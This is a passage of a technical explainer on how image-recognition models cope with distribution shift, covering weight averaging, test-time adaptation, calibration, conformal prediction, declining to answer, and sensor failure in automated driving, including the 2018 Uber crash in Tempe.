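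"Illusion" is a little strong, because an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of categories, so some of what CLIP learned from photographs carried over to drawings. The more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The result is also limited to changes in style. On the photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs had about as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data, so renditions were not the source of those gains. Photographs of overturned chairs and cluttered kitchens might have been, but nobody tested this by removing them from the training data.

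The 2023 and 2024 results are consistent with each other if CLIP can combine what it learns from different pictures. It may be able to name a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of other animals, but do badly if it has never trained on a sketch. Neither study tested this directly by removing every sketch of a dog from the training data and keeping the sketches of cats.

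### How fine-tuning loses robustness

A hospital or factory will usually want to fine-tune a general model on its own images. This makes the model more accurate on those images, but it can remove some of the robustness the model gained from training on varied data.

When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned their CLIP model on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five test sets with distribution shifts fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Accuracy fell by 12 points on ImageNet-A and by 9 on ImageNet-R. It rose by 6 points on ImageNetV2, but the usual linear trend between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy predicts a rise of nearly 11, so effective robustness on ImageNetV2 also fell, from about 5.7 points to 1.3.

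This probably happens because fine-tuning on ImageNet penalises errors only on ImageNet's photographs. Training will make a weight change that helps with these photographs even if it ruins the model's handling of cartoons, because the training set has too few cartoons for those errors to raise the penalty much. The model can also learn shortcuts that work on ImageNet, such as identifying objects by their usual backgrounds.

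The damage from fine-tuning is hard to notice from ordinary test scores. Two fine-tuning runs that differed only in learning rate scored within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet, but up to 8 points apart on shifted images.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT, which keeps a copy of the original model and averages it with the fine-tuned one, weight by weight:

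θ = (1 − α)θ_original + αθ_fine-tuned

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model, and α is a number from 0 to 1. If a weight was 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after, it becomes 0.50 when α is 0.5. The result is a single network of the same size, so it takes no more computation to run. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
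| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |

The averaged model beat both of the models it came from on every test, including ImageNet. On six other shifts, among them satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames, averaging raised scores by 1.7 to 23.2 points over fine-tuning alone and lowered them by at most 0.3 points on the ordinary images.

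The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. Averaging the weights of that layer is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each label. Suppose that for a sketch of a dog the original model gives "dog" 9 and "kettle" 4, while the fine-tuned one gives "dog" 5 and "kettle" 6. The averages are 7 for "dog" and 5 for "kettle", so the combined model labels the sketch correctly. This works because the original model favored "dog" by 5 points, while the fine-tuned model favored "kettle" by only 1. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model typically had the larger lead between its top two labels on shifted images, while the fine-tuned model had the larger lead on ImageNet. The two models also tended to make different mistakes.

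This simple argument fails when fine-tuning changes all the layers, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points usually gives a result no better than guessing. Averaging the original and fine-tuned models seems to work because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and doesn't move far from them, so the error stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Researchers have not yet settled why accuracy on shifted images peaks in the middle of that line.

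Choosing α has the same difficulty as choosing λ in the methods that train on several environments, but the choice mattered little in practice, since the best single α raised the average on the shifted sets only from 76.9% to 77.4%. Researchers have since applied the same averaging to text, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports gains on mathematics problems.

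### What web data leaves out

Few people post thermal images or labelled X-rays on the web. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) brings together 100 datasets of the kinds of image that web collections mostly lack, with 164,149 images in 564 categories. The datasets came from Roboflow Universe, a site where people share image data for practical jobs, such as finding defects in products or plastic in waste.

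The task is *detection*, drawing a box around each object as well as naming it. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100. It rises as a model finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes, and a box counts only if it overlaps the true one closely enough. A score of 30 therefore doesn't mean the model recognises 30% of the objects.

GroundingDINO, a detector that takes category names as text, performed best among the models tested without extra training. The researchers then fine-tuned it separately on each dataset, using ten labelled examples per category.

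| Kind of image | Names only | After fine-tuning on ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| Documents | 7.9 | 29.6 |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 37.5 |
| Sports | 13.0 | 33.1 |
| Aerial | 21.8 | 31.8 |
| Plants and animals | 28.2 | 40.8 |
| All 100 datasets | 15.7 | 33.3 |

On an older set of 13 datasets from the same site, which mostly contain more familiar objects, GroundingDINO had scored 49.2 from the names alone. Some of the difference comes from the labels rather than the images. The researchers deliberately included acronyms such as "DIP" and words that depend on context, such as "block" and "set" in volleyball. A person who had never watched volleyball would also fail on the volleyball terms. This problem differs from covariate shift, in which the model has already learned the category.

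Ten examples per category helped a lot, but small detectors trained on the full datasets did better, scoring about 55. The web data was still a useful starting point. With the same ten examples, YOLO detectors, which had learned from a much narrower collection, scored only 20 to 23.

Putting examples in the prompt worked less well. Qwen 2.5 VL rose from 5.4 with names only to 7.5 with pictures and written instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.2 with example pictures, but Robicheaux and colleagues give its score without them as 13.3 in one place and 5.6 in another, so it isn't clear whether the pictures lowered or raised its score. The scoring also puts these general models at a disadvantage because it uses a confidence score for each box, which they don't provide. Newer versions of all these models now exist.

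Better methods can achieve higher scores with the same few examples. In a June 2025 contest on 20 of the datasets, the winning team scored 50.1, compared with 33.3 for the researchers' best attempt.

### Whether more data keeps helping

More pictures of the same kinds usually move a model along the line that links ordinary and shifted accuracy. Getting above the line has generally required different kinds of pictures. In the 2024 experiment on renditions, models trained only on photographs and models trained on mixed data both improved with more data. From 4 million to 57 million pictures, the photograph-only models stayed at about 40% of the other models' accuracy on most rendition tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this ratio to hold for larger collections because it stayed steady over that fourteenfold increase. OpenAI's collection was already seven times larger than their biggest.

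Careful selection can also make up for a smaller training set. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the half of their 200 million pictures that least resembled six common test sets, and a model trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on all of them. This method requires the test images, so it can't be used to prepare for unknown conditions.

The following figures compare the accuracy, in per cent, of the large CLIP model of 2021 and the largest Perception Encoder model of 2025, which was trained in a similar way.

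| Test | CLIP, 2021 | Perception Encoder, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 92.6 |

The newer model is 10 points more accurate than CLIP on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness is almost the same, at about 5.6 points compared with CLIP's 5.7. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and in odd rooms, it gained 19 points, twice its gain on ImageNet. The four years of progress therefore seem to have helped most with unusual photographs. Scale may not explain all of the improvement, since the newer model also differs in its design and training method, and its training data included video.

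A search up to early December found no 2026 experiment that changed only the amount of training data. The undated, unfinished notes *VLM Robustness* compare more than 60 vision-language models with more than 60 image encoders and report that the vision-language models were more robust on average, and that this depended mainly on which image encoder they used. The notes give no accuracy figures, so they are weak evidence.

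Other results from 2026 suggest that scaling up has not removed some weaknesses. In the test with four views of a room, GPT-6 Astra Pro missed nearly all the rotated objects, while a small model improved greatly after training on a few hundred suitable questions. Those questions came from the same test, so the gain may not carry over to rotated objects elsewhere.

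## Adapting to new conditions and declining to answer

Retraining a model for a new condition takes time and labelled images, and neither is available when a camera is already in a sandstorm. *Test-time adaptation* instead adjusts the model while it is in use, using the unlabelled images coming in from the camera. A model can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

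ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which keep the values of each internal feature within a standard range. In ordinary use, such a layer calculates

normalised value = (value − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images.

Suppose a feature measures the strength of edges, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on clear photographs. A strong edge that scores 18 has a normalised value of 2. Fog that halves every contrast lowers that edge's score to 9, which the layer normalises to −0.25, the value of an edge slightly weaker than average. But the fog also halves the feature's mean and standard deviation, to 5 and 2. If a program recalculates both from the foggy images, the edge's normalised value returns to (9 − 5) / 2 = 2.

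Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this adaptation on ImageNet-C. Without labels, it raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. It also raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.5% in a network that augmentation with DeepAugment and AugMix had already made more robust.

About eight images were enough to beat the unadapted ResNet-50, and the gain levelled off after 16 to 32. For smaller numbers, Schneider and colleagues blended the old and new statistics:

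μ = (N × μ_training + n × μ_new) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of new images, and N is the number of images the training statistics count as. With N set to 16, adapting to even a single image was better than not adapting.

This adaptation method works best when a condition lasts, as with a sandstorm or dirt on a lens. It may help less with models trained on very large image collections. Schneider and colleagues found no gain for a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and a larger version did slightly worse with adaptation than without it.

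### One update of Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go further and change a few weights to make the model's predictions more confident. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*:

H = −(sum over all labels of p × ln p)

where p is a label's probability. With two labels, H is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when one label has all the probability. The method relies on the fact that predictions with lower entropy are more often right, which held on the corrupted images they examined.

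After normalising a feature, each layer multiplies it by a weight γ and adds a weight β. Tent changes only these two kinds of weight, which make up less than 1% of the network. One update goes as follows:

1. A batch of images, such as 64, enters the network, and every normalisation layer recalculates μ and σ from that batch.
2. The network gives its answers, and the program averages the entropy of the predictions.
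3. The program calculates whether raising or lowering each γ and β would reduce that average.
4. It changes them all slightly, and the next batch passes through the adjusted network.

A toy network has one feature x and two labels, "dog" and "kettle". Its score for "dog" over "kettle" is γx + β, where γ starts at 1 and β at 0. A foggy photograph gives x = 0.4, so the probability of "dog" is about 60%. Raising both weights lowers the entropy of this prediction. One step, much larger than those used in practice, raises γ to 1.038 and β to 0.096, which increases the probability of "dog" to 62.5%.

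On ImageNet-C, Tent reached an average accuracy of 56.0% with a ResNet-50, compared with 50.1% for re-estimating the statistics alone. The best training method in the comparison, which combined tuned noise with repainted photographs, reached 52.6%.

### How adaptation goes wrong

Tent's update does not depend on whether "dog" is the right answer. If the foggy photograph with x = 0.4 showed a kettle, the update would make the toy network more confident in its mistake. Raising β also makes the network more likely to label other images "dog". Before the update, it labels a photograph with x = −0.05 "kettle", with a probability of 51%. After the update, it labels the same photograph "dog", and the next update strengthens that answer too. In the worst case, the network ends up giving every image the same label, which researchers call *collapse*.

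A varied batch gives some protection, because photographs of other objects, such as kettles, pull β the other way. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation without this protection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. SAR is their own method.

| How the images arrived | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with Tent | Vision transformer | Transformer with Tent | Transformer with SAR |
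|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 18.0 | 0.1 | 29.9 | 47.7 | 56.3 |
| Sorted by category | 18.0 | 2.1 | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | 18.0 | 2.3 | 29.9 | 16.5 | 57.1 |

With 1,000 categories, guessing would score 0.1%. The ResNet-50 performs poorly because its normalisation statistics come from the batch. A single image gives a poor estimate of these statistics, and an average over noisy and foggy images suits neither kind. If every image in the batch shows a dog, a feature that responds to dogs' ears has a high mean, and subtracting that mean removes much of the evidence for "dog". Batches with only one category could easily occur in practice, since a wildlife camera may photograph the same herd for an hour.

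The vision transformer normalises each image separately, so it avoids this problem, but it can still collapse. When images with shot noise arrived sorted by category, Tent lowered its accuracy from 6.7% to 1.4%. Niu and colleagues traced such collapses to a few images that cause very large changes to the weights. Their method, SAR, excludes high-entropy images from the update and favours weights where small changes hardly affect the entropy. It also restores the original weights if the entropy becomes suspiciously low.

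Wang and colleagues reported a case in which their method, Tent, made recognition worse. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the digits in photographs of house numbers, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%. Tent makes a network more confident in its answers, which is unlikely to help when most of them are wrong to begin with.

### Adapting CLIP

CLIP is prone to confident errors on corrupted images. Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, report that a CLIP model classified 24.5% of images correctly at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, and that Tent raised this to only 25.2%. On images with Gaussian noise, Tent lowered accuracy from 11.1% to 5.2%. Their method, CDIM, averaged 36.9% and raised accuracy in fog from 35.9% to 45.6%.

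CDIM averages CLIP's scores with scores based on DINOv2, a network that learned from images without captions. It also replaces Tent's objective with

loss = average entropy of the predictions − entropy of the average prediction

Suppose a batch has two images and two labels. If the model gives one image a 90% chance of being a dog and the other a 90% chance of being a kettle, the average prediction is 50–50, and the loss is 0.33 − 0.69 = −0.37. If it gives both a 90% chance of being a dog, the loss is zero. Giving every image the same label therefore no longer minimizes the loss. The objective also ignores the entropy of the least certain 5% of each batch. It accounted for most of the improvement, reaching 33.8% on its own.

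The objective favours using all the labels about equally often. This suits ImageNet-C, which has equally many images in each category, but few real cameras record such an even mix. Given footage of a herd of deer, a model might start labelling some of them as other animals. Kim and colleagues also reset the model before each new type of corruption. Without resets, CDIM scored 34.6%, only half a point above an older method.

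Developers of these methods usually run the comparisons themselves. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20 methods in the same software. The table gives the average accuracy of some of them, in per cent. The natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the specialised sets include aircraft, flowers and satellite images.

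| Method | Natural shifts | Specialised sets | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unadapted | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Tent | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
| TPS, which shifts each label's text vector | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| OnZeta, which tracks how common each label is | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| DeYO, which selects images for Tent-like updates | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

No method was best in all three columns, so a user has to know roughly what kind of shift to expect. Two methods scored below 5% on corruptions, much worse than unadapted CLIP. DeYO's lead may not hold outside the laboratory. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) reports that DeYO's score fell below 20% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images when the categories arrived very unevenly, though with a different network.

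Some of the benefit doesn't require changing the model. A method called TPT makes several altered copies of an image, keeps the most confident predictions, and adjusts the caption wording to suit them. It averaged 59.9% accuracy on the natural shifts. ZERO, which only takes a vote among the confident copies, averaged 60.9% and took less time. When Huang and colleagues let TPT's adjustments build up from image to image, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

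The shared software also gives a reason to discount some published gains. Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Aware Prototype Learning with Negative Contrast*, report raising CLIP from 57.2% to 65.2% on the same four natural shifts. But their table lists an older method, TDA, at 63.9%, while Huang and colleagues measured it at 58.5%. The new method beats the best older method in its own paper's table by less than one point.

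There is less evidence for models that answer in text. *ClipTTT* (2026) adapts LLaVA-1.5 to corrupted images. After adaptation, the model's captions match the images better according to CLIP, especially where the original caption was poor. But CLIP also guides the adaptation, so a better CLIP score is weak evidence of a better caption.

### Declining the least certain images

When a model declines to classify an image, a person or another system has to handle the case. For example, a doctor may look at the scan, or a car may slow down. Declining is therefore worthwhile only if a large share of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

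Suppose a model names the objects in 1,000 clear images and gets 100 wrong. If it declines to answer on the 150 images it is least certain about, and 70 of those would have been errors, it makes 30 errors in 850 answers, or 3.5%. In fog, the same model gets 300 of 1,000 images wrong, and the 150 it declines include only 90 of those errors. It then makes 210 errors in 850 answers, or 24.7%.

Declining 150 images at random would remove about 15 errors in clear weather and 45 in fog. Declining the 150 images on which the model was least confident removed almost five times as many errors as random choice in clear weather, but only twice as many in fog. If 60% of any further images it declined in fog were errors, the model would have to decline about 470 of the 1,000 images to bring the error rate on the rest back to 3.5%. The real number would probably be higher, because the model would have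 to decline images on which it is more confident.

A program can decline every image for which the model's confidence is below a threshold, such as 70%, instead of declining a fixed number of images. It would then automatically decline more images in fog, but only if the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

### Calibration under shift

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are correct. The usual measure sorts answers into groups with similar confidence:

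expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of images in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model gives 600 of 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives the other 400 with 70% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A common correction, *temperature scaling*, divides all of a model's scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If there are two labels and their scores differ by 3, the model's confidence is 95%. Setting T to 1.5 reduces the difference to 2 and the confidence to 88%. Engineers choose the T that gives the best probabilities on labelled images held back from training, so the chosen T suits images like those.

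Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such corrections last under shift. They took networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Calibration got worse with every method as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images, but its calibration error rose significantly under strong distortion. The best method was an *ensemble*, which trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help at medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

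These results are for networks from 2019. Later work has found that larger models trained on more data tend to be better calibrated under shift, but adaptation can undo this. At the strongest severity of ImageNet-C, Kim and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.40 for CLIP with Tent, compared with 0.05 for CDIM. Many of the wrong answers from CLIP with Tent had a confidence above 95%, so a threshold of 70% would not exclude them.

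Good calibration is also not enough for choosing which images to decline. A model that is right on 80% of images and gives every answer a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, try to improve the choice of when CLIP should decline to answer. From as few as ten labelled images per category, they calculate the typical image vector for each category and how much the vectors vary. If CLIP answers "husky", the program measures how well the photograph's vector fits those of the labelled huskies, and averages this with CLIP's own confidence. The resulting score separated right from wrong answers better than earlier methods on all five image collections they tested. The method requires labelled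 images similar to those the model will be used on, though it tolerated some mismatch.

### Detecting out-of-distribution images

A photo of a dog in fog still has a correct label, so a model that declines to label it may give up a right answer. If a model's only labels are "dog" and "kettle", any label it gives a picture of a bicycle will be wrong. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to identify unfamiliar images of both kinds, and it matters most when none of the model's labels is correct.

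The simplest detector flags an image when the classifier's highest label probability is low. This often fails because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the available labels, even when none of them fits. Ovadia and colleagues gave pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, and most of the methods they tested produced confident answers. Other detectors measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. Distance is a separate source of evidence, but someone still has to choose a threshold, and a harmless change of style can also move an image a long way.

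### Telling a model that it may decline

Users of a closed chat model usually can't change its weights or see its probabilities, but they can change the prompt. Wang and Nalisnick (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and several Llama and Qwen models with one added instruction, which was to answer "unknown" if an image was too ambiguous to classify with confidence. Their paper, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, was published in 2026 as *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*

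On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with increasing amounts of noise, the models' accuracy fell steadily when the prompt did not mention declining to answer. When the prompt told them they could decline, they did so more often as the noise grew, and they were much more accurate on the images they did answer. The models could evidently identify many of the images that were too noisy to recognize, but they often guessed unless the prompt gave them the option to decline.

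The researchers also asked the models to sort photographs into ten categories and reject anything else. Of 3,000 photographs, 1,200 belonged to none of the categories. GPT-4o mini rejected 97.4% of these, and 96.4% of its rejections were correct, which means it wrongly rejected about 2.4% of the photographs that did belong. At the same error rates, if only 1% of the photographs belonged to none of the categories, about seven in ten rejections would be wrong.

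The instruction worked less reliably on specialised images. In one test, the models had to classify heart traces (ECGs) as normal or abnormal and reject random line patterns. GPT-4o mini rejected every random pattern, but only 36% of its rejections were correct because it also rejected almost 90% of the real heart traces. Llama 3.2 had the opposite problem and rejected only 31% of the random patterns. Qwen 2, with 7 billion parameters, did almost perfectly, while a Qwen 2.5 model ten times larger did badly, so size did not explain the differences.

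Galaxies were harder still. The models sorted 5,000 telescope pictures of galaxies by shape, and pictures were considered ambiguous if volunteers had earlier disagreed about them. Accuracy fell as the volunteers disagreed more, and letting the models decline to answer hardly improved it. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models lack the knowledge of galaxies needed to recognise an ambiguous one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving a model more information about galaxies.

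They found a way to predict the problem without labels. They had a model describe the same image 20 times, with some randomness, and measured how much the descriptions differed. The descriptions varied more for noisier photographs, and more for images the models declined than for those they answered. For galaxies, the variation did not change with how much the volunteers disagreed. A hospital could run this check on its own scans before relying on a model to decline. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

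### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a researcher has kept 999 labelled images out of training. For each image, a program calculates

s = 1 − (the probability the model gives to the correct label)

and sorts the results from smallest to largest. Say the 900th is 0.8. For a new image, the program then lists every label with a probability of at least 20%. A clear photograph may get only "dog", and a harder one "dog" and "wolf". The system can decline whenever the set has more than one label.

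If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, its s is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets.

The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift because the places are no longer equally likely. In fog, the model tends to give the correct label a lower probability, so s tends to be higher. If that probability is below 20% for 35% of foggy images, the sets will contain the correct label for only 65% of them. Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all images. If 5% of the images are foggy, the sets could contain the correct label for 92% of the clear images and only 52% of the foggy ones.

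The most direct repair is to collect new labelled images in fog and repeat the calculation. If that isn't possible, *weighted conformal prediction* reuses the old ones but counts each in proportion to

w = P_use(X) / P_train(X)

which is how much more common that kind of image is in use than it was among the labelled images. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labelled images are foggy, but half of the images in use are. Each foggy image then counts as 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and each clear one as 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53. This restores the guarantee if the shift is a pure covariate shift and the weights are right. But the result depends so heavily on 50 images that it is about as precise as one from 190 equally weighted images. If none of the labelled images are foggy, no weight can help.

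*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the sets as it goes along. It keeps a working miss rate, a, which sets the threshold, and updates it after each image:

new a = a + 0.01 × (0.10 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the correct label and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers a by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses, so the long-run miss rate comes out at about 10% whatever the weather does. The sets may still miss often when fog first arrives, and they may grow too large to be useful. The method also has to receive the correct label soon after each answer. A factory that inspects its products again before shipping could supply this, but a camera whose pictures nobody checks could not.

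## Driving in fog, smoke and glare

A hospital's program can set aside a scan it can't classify confidently, whereas a moving car has to brake, steer or hand over to a driver within a few seconds, even if its software can't confidently identify the object ahead. An unnecessary emergency stop can itself cause a crash.

### From sensor to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing a road 60 metres ahead of a car. She is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. An automated driving system typically deals with her in stages:

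1. *Sensing.* Cameras record the light that reaches them. *Lidar* sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and *radar* does the same with radio waves. Both kinds of wave travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after 0.4 microseconds came from something 60 metres away.
2. *Detection.* A program picks out a group of pixels or echoes as an object and estimates its position.
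3. *Classification.* It labels the object "pedestrian", "vehicle", "bicycle" or "unknown".
4. *Tracking.* It links detections from successive moments to work out how the object is moving. If she was 6 metres to the left and half a second later is 5.25 metres to the left, she is approaching at 1.5 metres per second.
5. *Prediction.* It estimates where the object will be next. After 4 seconds, the pedestrian and the car will be in the same place.
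6. *Planning and braking.* It chooses what to do. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop.

The car has about 37 metres to spare if it detects her at once. If fog hides her until she is 20 metres away, it can't stop in time, even if every later stage works perfectly. Some newer systems use one large network to do several of these stages together, which makes it harder to find where an error began.

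### How each sensor degrades

Fog scatters light on its way from an object to a camera and adds scattered light of its own. The effect grows with distance:

contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−βd)

where β is larger in thicker fog. A visibility of 100 metres means roughly that 5% of the contrast is left at that distance, which makes β about 0.03 per metre. A pedestrian 20 metres away then keeps 55% of her contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 22%.

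Glare can erase the edges of objects in an image. A camera pixel has a maximum value, such as 255. If low sun pushes both a white lorry and the sky behind it above that maximum, the camera records 255 for both, and the lorry's edge disappears. A network can often compensate for a darkened image, but later processing cannot recover a difference in brightness that the camera did not record.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night. But fog weakens each pulse on the way to the object and again on the way back. The fraction of light that remains is e^(−2βd), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the object. When visibility is 100 metres, only 5% remains for an object 50 metres away. Fog, smoke and dust also reflect some of the light straight back, and these echoes can look like a solid object close to the car.

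Radar is the sensor least affected by fog. Its waves are millimetres to about a centimetre long, while fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, so the waves pass them almost undisturbed. Radar also measures an object's speed towards or away from the car directly, from the change in frequency of the echo. But its picture is coarse. If the measured direction is off by 2 degrees, an object 60 metres away appears 2.1 metres to the side of its true position, which may put it in the wrong lane. People reflect radio waves more weakly than cars do, while metal signs over the road reflect them strongly. Radar also can't distinguish a red traffic light from a green one.

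### When sensors disagree

Suppose that in fog a camera misses 30% of pedestrians and a radar misses 10%. If their misses are independent, only 3% of pedestrians are missed by both. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian would detect 97% of them, but it would also brake for each sensor's false alarms. A car that brakes only when both report one would have fewer false alarms but detect only 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of pedestrians. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a child behind a parked van is hidden from all the car's sensors.

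A better method is to weigh each reading by how reliable the sensor is in the current conditions. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead 1% of the time. The radar reports one for 90% of real obstacles and for 5% of clear roads, perhaps because of a metal sign. It now reports an obstacle, while the camera reports a clear road. In good light, the camera wrongly reports a clear road for 2% of obstacles, and it correctly reports one for 99% of clear roads. By Bayes' theorem,

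P(obstacle) = (0.01 × 0.90 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.4%

If the camera misses 60% of obstacles in fog, the same two readings give a probability of an obstacle of about 10%. The car should probably ignore the radar in good light and slow down in fog. To do this, the program needs a way to detect that fog is affecting the camera. If it treats the camera as equally reliable in all weather, it loses much of the benefit of the radar.

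### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, so the weather played no part. The unusual condition was a pedestrian with a bicycle crossing where there was no crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

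| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
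| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar and lidar detected her early enough, radar at 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 0.4 seconds later. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, so radar and lidar can add useful warning time at night.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and a rule in the tracking stage made that mistake much worse. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. One position isn't enough to calculate a speed, so the software usually treated the object as stationary until it had more. If the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough, the software assumed that the object would travel along its lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. An unknown object had no assumed goal,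 so the software treated it as static.

Her sideways movement was the same whichever label the software gave her. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have calculated that she was moving into the car's path without identifying her. A car has to avoid an object of that size whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or something unknown, so the wrong label need not have led to her death.

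The delay left the car too little distance to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and had also limited how quickly the braking could increase. From the recorded speed of about 45 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first classified the object as a bicycle, and about 22 metres away when the software finally predicted a collision.

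Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres, so its software suppressed braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

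The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and partly because the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

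Recognition was therefore only one of several failures. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it also blamed Uber's poor management of safety risks. The operator had been looking down for 5 of the last 6 seconds before the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, but those trips evidently did little to prepare the software for something that rarely happened on them.

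### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

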